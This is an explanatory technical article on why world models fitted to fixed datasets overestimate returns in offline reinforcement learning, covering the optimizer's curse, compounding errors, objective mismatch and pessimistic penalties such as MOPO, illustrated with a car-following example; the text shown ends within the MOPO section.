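# Overoptimism in world models learned from fixed datasets

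## World models, maximum likelihood and acting from a fixed dataset

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an environment will do next, given its current state and an action. Most world models predict the next state or observation, and many also predict the reward. The idea comes from control, where Schmidhuber gave the name to a module that predicts a controller's future inputs from its past inputs and actions. In 2018 Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a simulation generated by such a model, then moved the agent to the real task. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) list three properties that separate a world model from an ordinary predictor. Its predictions depend on the action, it can run step by step to produce a trajectory (a rollout), and its output is used to decide what to do.

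Reinforcement learning methods learn to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Ordinarily the learner tries actions, observes the results and corrects itself. In offline reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed dataset and no contact with the environment until the finished policy goes into use. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. Nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but there are records of the treatments physicians chose and what followed. In robotics and driving, trial and error is possible but slow, expensive or dangerous. If a model trained offline predicts a very good result for an action that nobody ever tried, no trial will correct the prediction before the policy is used.

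### A car behind another car

In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a toy driving problem simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. A car follows a leader along a straight line. In half of the runs, the leader brakes hard at the last possible moment, stops just short of the 70-metre mark, and then continues. In the other half, it speeds up at once and stays at top speed. The car behind cannot tell beforehand which the leader will do. Both vehicles have a top speed of 10 metres per second, and a run ends after ten seconds or at a crash.

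The *state* $s$ consists of the positions and speeds of both cars. The *action* $a$ is the follower's acceleration, between −1 and 1 metre per second squared. The *transition probability* $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$, and here the randomness comes from the leader. The *reward* $r$ is the distance covered in a time step, less 100 if the car crashes. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the return is the number of metres driven, minus 100 for a crash.

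A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule, which may be random, for choosing an action in each state. For example, "keep a two-second gap" is a policy. The *behaviour policy* is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recorded data. Villaflor and colleagues recorded about 100,000 steps from automatic controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which ran into the leader.

Put together, these pieces give the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy:

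$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The quantity to maximise is the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. The product mixes two kinds of factor. The driver chooses $\pi$, and nobody in the following car chooses $T$. A method that treats the whole product as open to choice is in effect choosing what the leader does.

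### What maximum likelihood settles and what it leaves open

The standard way to fit a world model is to adjust it until the recorded outcomes are as probable as possible under it. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, write the objective as

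$$m_{\mathcal{D}} = \arg\max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log m(r, s' \mid s, a)\right].$$

In practice, training computes the negative of this average over a sample of trajectories and repeatedly moves the model's parameters a small step down its gradient (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

What the solution looks like is easiest to see with a finite number of states, leaving the reward aside. Suppose the pair $(s,a)$ occurs $N(s,a)$ times in the data and state $s'$ follows on $N(s,a,s')$ of those occasions. The pair then contributes $\sum_{s'} N(s,a,s') \log m(s' \mid s,a)$ to the total. Since the probabilities must add up to one, this sum is largest when

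$$m(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{N(s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}.$$

So the fit reproduces the observed frequencies. If the records hold 1,000 cases of the follower doing the same thing in the same situation, and the leader braked in 510 of them, the fitted probability of braking is 0.51. This assumes a model flexible enough to represent both outcomes. When states are continuous, as real positions and speeds are, hardly any state-action pair occurs twice, and the fit has to smooth over neighbouring pairs. With few records, the observed frequencies can be far from the true probabilities. If braking and speeding up are equally likely, there is a one in eight chance that the leader speeds up in all of three recorded cases, and the fitted probability of braking is then zero.

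If a pair never occurs in the dataset, the sum has no term for it. Every prediction for that pair therefore gives the same likelihood, which is why Ni and colleagues call the empirical model undefined there. Suppose no recorded controller ever followed three metres behind the leader at full speed. A neural network will still produce a prediction for that situation, because it produces one for any input. But the prediction comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the records of other situations, and the objective does not penalise errors in it.

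These gaps matter because a policy has to act differently from the behaviour policy to beat it, which takes it at least partly outside the data. Levine and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as answering "what if" questions, and they call the resulting mismatch between the data and the situations that the new policy meets *distribution shift*. They illustrate its effect with a case that ought to be easy, in which a learner receives the optimal action for every recorded state and imitates it with error rate $\varepsilon$ on states like those in the data. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes still grows as $H^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where the error rate $\varepsilon$ no longer holds and more mistakes follow. If the learner can instead collect new states by running its own policy, and receives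 the optimal actions for those, the bound falls to the order of $H\varepsilon$. With an error rate of one per cent and 100 steps, the first bound is about 100 mistakes, or one per step, and the second is about one mistake in the whole run.

### Three ways to get actions from the fit

One way is to search over predicted trajectories at the moment of decision, which Murphy calls decision-time planning. The planner generates candidate futures in the model, scores them, takes the first action of the best one, observes the actual result and plans again. A careful planner scores a sequence of actions by its average return over the outcomes the model predicts, so the score for "accelerate" includes the runs in which the leader brakes. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, searching every action and outcome to depth $d$ takes on the order of $(|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|)^d$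 steps, so practical planners take shortcuts. Trajectory Transformer, a 2021 sequence model of states, actions and rewards, uses a form of beam search, a technique from language processing that extends several candidate sequences at once and discards the weakest. As Villaflor and colleagues describe it, the search extends actions and resulting states together and keeps the trajectories with the highest estimated return, so it ranks individual trajectories instead of averaging over the possible outcomes of each action sequence.

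Another way is to train a policy inside the model, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to improve it on simulated rollouts. At run time only the policy is needed, which is faster than searching afresh at every step. A recent example in Murphy's survey is Dreamer 4, which fits a video world model to 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the game Minecraft, including their keyboard and mouse actions. The policy first learns to imitate the players and then improves entirely on imagined play. According to Murphy, the simulation was accurate enough for this to work because the recordings were extensive and diverse and the model was more expressive.

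*Return conditioning* uses neither search nor practice. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a sequence model to output actions given the past states, the past actions and a desired return. To use it, one enters a high desired return, and the model outputs an action that the data associate with returns of that size. For the car, entering 100 gives roughly what the recorded controllers did in runs that covered 100 metres. Strictly speaking, the method has no world model, and Villaflor and colleagues classify it as model-free. It captures the consequences of actions only through the association between actions and returns. It is relevant here because it also fits a predictor to recorded trajectories and then uses the fit to pick actions better than the recorded average.

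### Uncertainty that more data would remove, and randomness that stays

A prediction about the car can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance. As far as the follower can tell, the leader is as likely to brake as not, and a million more recorded runs would make the estimate of that probability more precise without making the next run more predictable. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty. The second is lack of knowledge, which is called *epistemic* uncertainty. What happens at three metres' distance and full speed is uncertain because nobody recorded it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but could settle the second with a dictionary.

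A single predicted probability often combines both kinds of uncertainty. One model may give braking a probability of 0.5 after 100,000 runs and another may give it 0.5 after two, but only the second forecast is likely to change much with more data. A common way to tell these cases apart is to train an *ensemble* of several models on the same data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018), each network in the ensemble outputs a probability distribution. The spread of that distribution represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks far from the data represents epistemic uncertainty.

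The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the state includes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature to the description of a case can resolve uncertainty that looked like chance. The follower observes only positions and speeds, and given those observations the leader's braking is random. If the follower could also observe the leader's intentions, the braking would no longer be random.

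Whether more data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, as it is usually said to, depends on where the data come from, which is important for fixed datasets. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips, while the label at a second place equals a hidden bit. The uncertainty about the second place stays at exactly one bit no matter how many labels come from the first, but a single label from the second place removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce. Another 100,000 steps from the same cautious controllers would not help answer the three-metre question, but a few runs by a bolder driver would go a long way towards answering it. Young also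 shows that a little overlap does not help much. If a fraction $\eta$ of the data comes from the place in question, $n$ samples reduce the uncertainty by essentially nothing unless $\eta$ is at least around $1/n$.

### Overoptimism

*Overoptimism* is the return predicted for the chosen action or policy minus the return it really obtains on average. Write $\hat{\pi}$ for the chosen policy, $m^*$ for the true environment, $J(\hat{\pi}, m^*)$ for the expected return of the policy there, and $\hat{R}$ for the predicted return on the strength of which the method chose it. Then

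$$\text{overoptimism} = \hat{R} - J(\hat{\pi}, m^*).$$

For a policy trained inside a model $\hat{m}$, the prediction $\hat{R}$ is the expected return in that model, $J(\hat{\pi}, \hat{m})$. For a search that ranks single trajectories, it is the score of the winning trajectory, and for return conditioning, it is the number the user entered. The definition concerns averages, so one unlucky drive is not evidence of overoptimism. Overoptimism does harm only when the overstatement is uneven enough to rank a worse action first. A model that overstates every option by ten metres leads to the same choice as a perfect model.

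A planner can be overoptimistic even when its model is accurate. Suppose the follower can either drive at full speed or hang back, and a perfect model gives the leader a one-half probability of speeding up and a one-half probability of braking. At full speed, the follower covers close to 100 metres if the leader speeds up. If the leader brakes, the follower crashes after a little under 70 metres, for a return of about −30. The average return is 35, while hanging back earns 70 either way. A planner that averages over outcomes therefore hangs back and gets the return it predicted. A planner that searches the same model for the best single trajectory finds the one worth 100, drives at full speed and earns 35 on average. It overestimates its return by 65 metres, and more data would not reduce this error because the model is already correct. Villaflor and colleagues make the same argument about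 Trajectory Transformer, whose search can favour the lucky outcome even when the model predicts every transition correctly.

Overoptimism has four main causes, which call for different remedies. First, searching for the highest predicted return tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates, which *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls policy exploitation. Second, a fitted model can lose the bad outcomes of a random event. For example, a lead vehicle that often braked in the data may hardly ever brake in the model's rollouts. Third, a planner or a return-conditioned policy can credit an action for an outcome that was due to chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues that conditioning on outcomes can cause this error at any scale and with any amount of data. Fourth, when the data consist mostly of successful attempts, a model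 may predict success even for actions that should fail. *MiraBench* (2026) attributes this tendency to a "learned success prior", and *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) aims to correct it in robot world models.

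## Why choosing the best-looking action turns model error into overestimation

A model's errors can average to zero across all actions and still make the selected action look better than it is. An action is more likely to have the highest predicted return if the model overestimates it, so the highest prediction is too high on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. They were concerned with estimates such as a consultant's valuations of several projects, but the same argument applies to a planner that compares actions in a world model.

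Let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ be the true values of $n$ actions and $V_1,\dots,V_n$ the estimates, each unbiased, so that $\mathbb{E}[V_i]=\mu_i$. Write $i^*$ for the action with the highest estimate and $k$ for the action that is really best. Then, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*,

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\ \ge\ V_{i^*}-\mu_k\ \ge\ V_k-\mu_k .$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no true value exceeds $\mu_k$, and the right-hand one holds because no estimate exceeds $V_{i^*}$. Because $k$ depends only on the true values, $V_k$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mu_k$, so $V_k-\mu_k$ averages zero. The overestimate $V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}$ therefore averages at least zero. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that this average is exactly zero only if the highest estimate always belongs to the best action.

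How large the overestimate is depends partly on the number of actions. Suppose all of them are equally good and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The average overestimate is then the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws, which follows from a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

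where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. This comes to 0.56 for two actions, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. The result scales with the errors. If predictions of distance driven are typically off by ten metres, the best-looking of 100 equally good actions will look about 25 metres better than it is. Better predictions help more than a narrower search here: halving the errors with 100 actions brings the overestimate down to 1.25, while cutting the number of actions to ten only brings it down to 1.54.

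Overestimation is greatest when the actions are equally good. With three equally good actions, the average overestimate is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if their true values are −1, 0 and 1, and to 0.07 if they are −3, 0 and 3, because the best action then nearly always has the highest estimate. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007); the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. Overestimation is also smaller when the actions share errors. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average overestimate is half the fixed amount. If both estimates are always too high or too low together, the average overestimate is zero.

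Planners tend to recreate the worst case, because they refine their candidates until many are almost equally good. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, studied planners that sample action sequences, predict where each one leads, and prefer those that end closest to a goal. In each state, they froze the planner's final candidates and executed 128 of them in a simulator to find their true outcomes. Having more candidates kept improving the choice when they selected by true outcome, but the improvement levelled off when they selected by the model's predictions. This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, in which the overestimate from choosing among $L$ nearly tied candidates grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$ for errors of size $\sigma$. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, tripling the number of samples did not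 improve the success rate, which was 89.3% with the extra samples and 89.6% without them.

### Why the search leads outside the data

If all the actions are equally good, the overestimate does no harm, because every choice has the same value. It does harm when the model's estimates are much more accurate for some actions than for others. In the example of the car that follows a leader, full speed is worth 100 metres if the leader speeds up and −30 if it brakes, and hanging back is worth 70. A model that estimates the probability of braking from $N$ recorded cases has a typical error of $65/\sqrt{N}$ metres in its value for full speed. With 10,000 cases the error is 0.65 metres, far too little to make full speed look better than hanging back. With four cases it is 32.5 metres, and there is a one in sixteen chance that no leader braked in any of them, which would lead the model to value full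 speed at 100. With no cases, the data put no limit on the error.

A one-in-sixteen chance of such a mistake grows when a search compares many actions. Suppose one well-recorded action has a value of 1, which the model estimates exactly, while ten rarely recorded actions have a value of 0 and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with standard deviation 1. At least one of the ten will have a higher estimate than the good action about 82% of the time. The planner's predicted return will average about 1.6, but its actual return will average 0.18. With 100 rarely recorded actions instead of ten, the planner will almost never choose the good one.

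A policy trained inside the model makes the same selection gradually. Each update makes actions with a higher predicted return more likely, so the policy drifts towards actions the model overestimates. Large overestimates occur mostly where data are scarce, so the policy tends to move there. The model may underestimate other unfamiliar actions just as badly, but the policy avoids those, so they do not offset the overestimates in its predicted return. *SimuDICE* (Brita, Bongers and Oliehoek, 2024) warns that planning where data are scarce without safeguards can produce "hallucinated" states, unrealistic situations from which the rollout continues as if they were real.

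The drift can start with the first candidates a planner tries. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) analyses planners that choose among learned skills, which are compact codes for short sequences of actions. The model has seen only skills from the data, but the planner may sample from a different distribution. The paper bounds the error on the planner's first candidates by the error on the training skills plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the two distributions. Matching the distributions removes the penalty, but the result covers only those first candidates and a single step of prediction. Later rounds of search concentrate on the best-scoring candidates, which can reintroduce the mismatch.

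The optimizer's curse has two standard remedies, but neither makes up for missing data. One is to select an action with one set of estimates and predict its value with a second, independent set. This removes the bias from the prediction but does not change which action is selected, and it requires unbiased estimates, which nobody has for actions outside the data. The other is Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about the action's value, so that noisy estimates move further towards the prior than precise ones. If the prior is right, the average disappointment is zero. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker has to get the prior from somewhere, and for an action without records, the estimated value comes entirely from the prior.

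### How a small error per step grows with the horizon

So far, each action has had a single value with a single error. A rollout has many steps, and an error at one step changes the state from which the model makes its next prediction. The standard result about this is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the difference between a policy's returns in two models, given how much the models differ at each step.

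Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the learned model has the rewards right. Let $\delta$ be the largest *total variation distance* between the true and the predicted distribution of the next state, over all states and actions. This is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. In this notation, the original lemma bounds the error in the predicted value of any policy by

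$$\frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced this with the best possible bound,

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

A later proof bounds the overlap between the two models, meaning how much probability they both place on the same states. This overlap is at least $1-\delta$ after one step and at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps. The original proof in effect adds $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, so over a long horizon the total can exceed 100%.

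For a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the two bounds come out as follows.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Highest possible return | Original bound on the error | Tight bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter to the return. Lengthening it from 10 to 100 steps raises the tight bound from about 8% of the highest possible return to about 50%. Lobel and Parr prove that the bound is tight with a two-state example, in which one state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives none. Suppose the agent actually has a 1% chance per step of moving from the rewarding state to the other, from which it never returns, but the model omits this transition. With $\gamma=0.99$, the model predicts a return of 100, while the agent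 gets 50.25 on average.

The guarantee is even weaker for a policy chosen using the model. The model may underestimate the best policy's value by as much as the bound and overestimate the chosen policy's value by the same amount, so the chosen policy can be worse than the best one by up to twice the bound. In the 100-step case, that is 99.5 out of 100, which is effectively no guarantee. This is one reason some offline methods keep their rollouts short.

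Long-range planning can also fail for reasons other than compounding errors. In a simple navigation task, a planner using LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts compact encodings of images, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this drop to the objective used to score plans and concludes that the model needed no improvement.

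### Objective mismatch

The simulation lemma assumes that the error is at most $\delta$ for every state and action. Maximum likelihood training doesn't guarantee this, because it fits the model to the recorded transitions on average. A situation that makes up half of the data has 5,000 times as much influence on the fit as one that makes up a ten-thousandth, even though the new policy may spend most of its time in the rare one. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Training optimises the likelihood of one-step predictions, in the hope that the return from acting on them will also improve.

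Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Alternating Offline Model Training and Policy Learning*, derived an error bound that makes the mismatch explicit. In place of the largest error anywhere, it uses an average over the data in which each state-action pair has the weight

$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_{\pi_b}(s,a)},$$

the frequency with which the new policy $\pi$ visits the pair, divided by its frequency under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. If a pair accounts for one in 10,000 recorded steps but one in ten of the new policy's steps, errors there count 1,000 times over. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the model by weighted maximum likelihood, re-estimating the weights as the policy changed, and also pulled the policy towards the data. On a standard set of offline benchmarks the results were mixed. The method scored 180.0 on the largest maze, where the next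 best method scored 138.5, but 51.7 on one dataset for a running robot, where the best scored 73.0. Weighting also has a built-in limit, since it can only redistribute the model's effort among transitions that somebody recorded. For a pair missing from the data the denominator is zero.

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot to test how closely likelihood tracks return. Models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward when they measured likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour, but there was no clear trend when they used data spread across the whole state space. They also adjusted the last layer of one cart model, about 1% of its parameters, to make the controller do worse without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for this failure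 on purpose, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one, only that a good likelihood score can't rule it out.

The frozen candidates of Lu and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because every model has to choose among the same plans. They continued training released world models in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the selected plans improved significantly in only seven. In one cube-moving case, the error fell by 23% but the selected plans were no better. Training had changed 80% of the selections there, but 13% got better, 16% got worse and the rest were ties. This happens because much of a model's error is shared by all candidates and raises or lowers their scores together, so removing it reduces prediction error without changing the ranking. On a separate set of test states, better selection correlated at 0.82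 with reductions in the part of the error that can change the ranking, and at 0.61 with reductions in total prediction error.

Lower prediction error can even accompany worse plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWorldModel and finds that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three for distant goals. The versions also differed in how many past frames they used, so accuracy may not be the cause. Still, the finding is consistent with a survey of the wider literature by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which concluded that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of actions.

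### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

If what matters is the ranking, it is natural to define exploitation in terms of rankings too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) does this. Two models $m$ and $m'$ are *exploitable*, relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a reward function, if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J(\pi,m)>J(\pi',m)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi',m')>J(\pi,m').$$

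If $m$ is the real environment and $m'$ the learned model, then $\pi$ is better in reality but $\pi'$ has the higher value in the model. In the car example, full speed is really worth 35 and hanging back is worth 70. A model reverses this order if its estimated probability of braking is below about 0.23. An estimate of 0.4 is still wrong but preserves the order.

With so few policies to compare, a moderate error may do no harm. For large sets of policies, the paper's main theorem shows that a pair of models is exploitable if the policy set contains an *open set*, meaning some policy together with all the policies that differ from it by small enough changes in action probabilities. The theorem excludes models in which every policy earns the same and pairs of models that rank all the policies identically.

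The proof is based on how the return changes as the action probabilities vary. At any policy, each model has a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other. Taking a step forwards and a step backwards along that change gives two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the directions instead agree throughout the open set, they agree for all policies, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. The two models then rank all policies identically, a case the theorem excludes.

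The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because each of these sets contains an open set. The same result holds for the set of all policies when policies may change their behaviour over time.

Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies removes the open set, but it does not guarantee that an imperfect but harmless substitute for the true model exists. Skalse and colleagues argued in 2022 for such a guarantee in *reward hacking*, where the model is right and the reward function is wrong. For almost any finite list of policies and any reward function, they argued, there is a substitute reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two of them as equal. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample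 to the corresponding claim about models, with two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns the reward at every step whatever the transitions are, one never earns it, and the third always falls in between. All possible models therefore rank the three policies identically, so there is no imperfect but harmless substitute. Nothing gets exploited in this example, so the paper's remark that exploitation "persists" on finite sets goes further than the counterexample does. The conditions under which a harmless substitute exists remain an open question.

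Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a relaxed notion. Two models are *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if they disagree about some pair of policies and each model puts the difference at more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tight simulation lemma leads to a *safe horizon*

$$H=c+\sqrt{c^2+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}},\qquad c=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

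If the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H$, no such reversal exists in any set of policies. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, meaning the designer tolerates reversals worth up to one step of full reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate, with $\delta=0.0001$, extends the safe horizon only to 101 steps. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

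### What the exploitability theorems leave open

The theorems prove that a reversed pair exists, but they don't establish whether a given planner or learning algorithm will ever find it, or how much return the reversal would lose. The main theorem doesn't depend on the size of the model's error, so it applies even to excellent models. A reversal between two mediocre policies is harmless if the model still ranks the best policy first. If two policies are both within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the real environment, picking the worse one loses at most $\varepsilon$ of return.

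The safe horizon takes the size of the error into account, but it describes the worst case. The paper compares it with two exploitable pairs of three-state models with a discount factor of 0.9. In one pair, $\delta$ is 0.81 and the largest actual reversal is 0.66, while the theorem allows up to 8.79. In the other, $\delta$ is 0.64 and the largest reversal is 4.35, while the theorem allows up to 8.52. The pair with the smaller prediction error therefore has the much larger reversal, which is another example of objective mismatch. All these results assume a finite number of states and actions. The safe horizon also needs a $\delta$ that holds everywhere, which a fixed dataset cannot establish for state-action pairs it does not contain.

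### When optimism helps

Overestimation is often useful for an agent that can keep trying things, because it leads the agent to test what it does not know. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and another is worth 8. If the agent overestimates the second action at 12, it tries it, and the results bring the estimate down to 8. If early bad luck makes the agent underestimate the second action at 3, it sticks with the familiar one, collects no more data on the alternative, and never corrects the mistake. The errors that persist in agents that keep interacting are therefore underestimates. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh et al., 2026) describes this as a known bias of maximum likelihood. The fitted model becomes accurate about the actions the agent takes but may stay wrong about the rest, so the agent can settle on a policy that is optimal in the model but suboptimal in the real environment.

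Their remedy is a method that Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982, *reward-biased maximum likelihood*. After $t$ steps, the agent chooses the model $m$ that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\max_\pi J(\pi,m)+\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau<t}\log m(s_{\tau+1}\mid s_\tau,a_\tau),$$

so that among models which fit the data about equally well, it prefers the one that promises the higher return. The weight $\alpha(t)$ has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that $t\,\alpha(t)$ grows without limit. To apply the idea to large neural networks, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues added a training term that makes imagined transitions more likely if they lead to better returns than expected. The term has the same form as an ordinary policy update, with the environment's transitions in place of the agent's actions. In the car example, it would make the leader more likely to speed up. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited experience,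 it raised the average score of the world-model agent DreamerV3 from 97% to 153% of the human level.

Optimism can also help a model that starts from a fixed dataset if the model keeps learning during use. In *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) took models pre-trained offline, changed the appearance or physics of the tasks, and let the models update after every action. Updating on prediction error alone raised the success rate by 6.9 percentage points on average. Adding a term that favoured models in which the planner's candidate plans came closer to the goal raised it by 13.5 points. On one navigation task, however, both kinds of update lowered success when the images were corrupted.

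In each of these experiments, the agent acts on an optimistic prediction, observes what happens, and adds the result to the data. Without that last step, nothing corrects the optimism. For state-action pairs missing from the dataset, the reward-biased objective can favor a model that predicts the best possible outcome, because this does not reduce the likelihood of the data. The policy then seeks out those pairs. Many offline methods therefore build in the opposite bias and lower the estimated value of actions that the data do not support.

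## Pessimism: penalising or opposing predictions the data do not support

A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty is larger when fewer data support the estimate. In the example of the car that follows a leader, the estimated value of full speed has a typical error of at most $65/\sqrt{N}$ metres after $N$ recorded cases. Suppose the planner subtracts $65/\sqrt{N}$ from every estimate, and the records contain 10,000 cases of hanging back and four of full speed, in all of which the leader sped up. The penalty reduces the estimate for hanging back from 70 to 69.35 and the estimate for full speed from 100 to 67.5, so the planner hangs back. If the leader really brakes half the time, full speed is worth only 35, and the penalty has improved the expected result by 35 metres.

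If the leader instead brakes only one time in ten, full speed is worth 87. The records and the penalty are the same as before, so the planner hangs back again, and this time it loses 17 metres. Halving the penalty would correct this mistake but bring back the earlier one, because the records do not show which of the two roads the planner is on.

In this example, the penalty does more harm than good on average. If the leader brakes half the time, all four recorded cases lack braking in only one dataset in sixteen, so the penalty gains about 2 metres on average. If the leader brakes one time in ten, the penalty loses about 11 metres on average, because it rules out full speed regardless of what happened in the four cases. Penalties help when many alternatives are rarely recorded. In the earlier calculation with one well-recorded action worth 1 and ten rarely recorded actions worth 0, a planner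 without a penalty averaged 0.18. Subtracting 2, twice the standard deviation of the error, from the estimated value of each rarely recorded action raises this to 0.99.

### MOPO: a penalty at every step of a rollout

A planner that uses a world model needs a penalty for each step of a rollout, including steps through states that no record matches exactly. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, worked out such a penalty and the conditions under which it gives a guarantee. Their method first fits an ensemble of neural networks by maximum likelihood, each of which outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. It then starts short rollouts from recorded states, using the current policy to choose actions and the networks to predict what follows. It replaces each predicted reward $r$ with

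$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error for that state and action and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy on a mixture of recorded and generated steps, and the cycle repeats.

The guarantee starts from the error of a single step. Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities, $\hat T$ the model's, and $V^\pi(s)$ the return that policy $\pi$ would really earn from state $s$ onwards. The model's error at a state-action pair, measured in return, is

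$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\left[V^\pi(s')\right].$$

It is positive if the model predicts better next states than really follow. Replacing the model with the real environment one step at a time, and adding up the differences, gives

$$J(\pi,\hat m)-J(\pi,m^*)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat m}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The expectation is over rollouts in the model, which the algorithm can generate without interacting with the environment. But the algorithm cannot compute $G$, because $V^\pi$ and $T$ are unknown. With rewards between 0 and 1, $V^\pi$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $|G|$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between $\hat T$ and $T$.

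The proof then assumes that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. With $\lambda=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, it follows that

$$J(\pi,m^*)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat m}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(r_t-\lambda u(s_t,a_t)\right)\right]=\tilde J(\pi).$$

For every policy, the penalised return $\tilde J$ is therefore a lower bound on the true return, so a planner that reports $\tilde J$ as its prediction cannot be overoptimistic.

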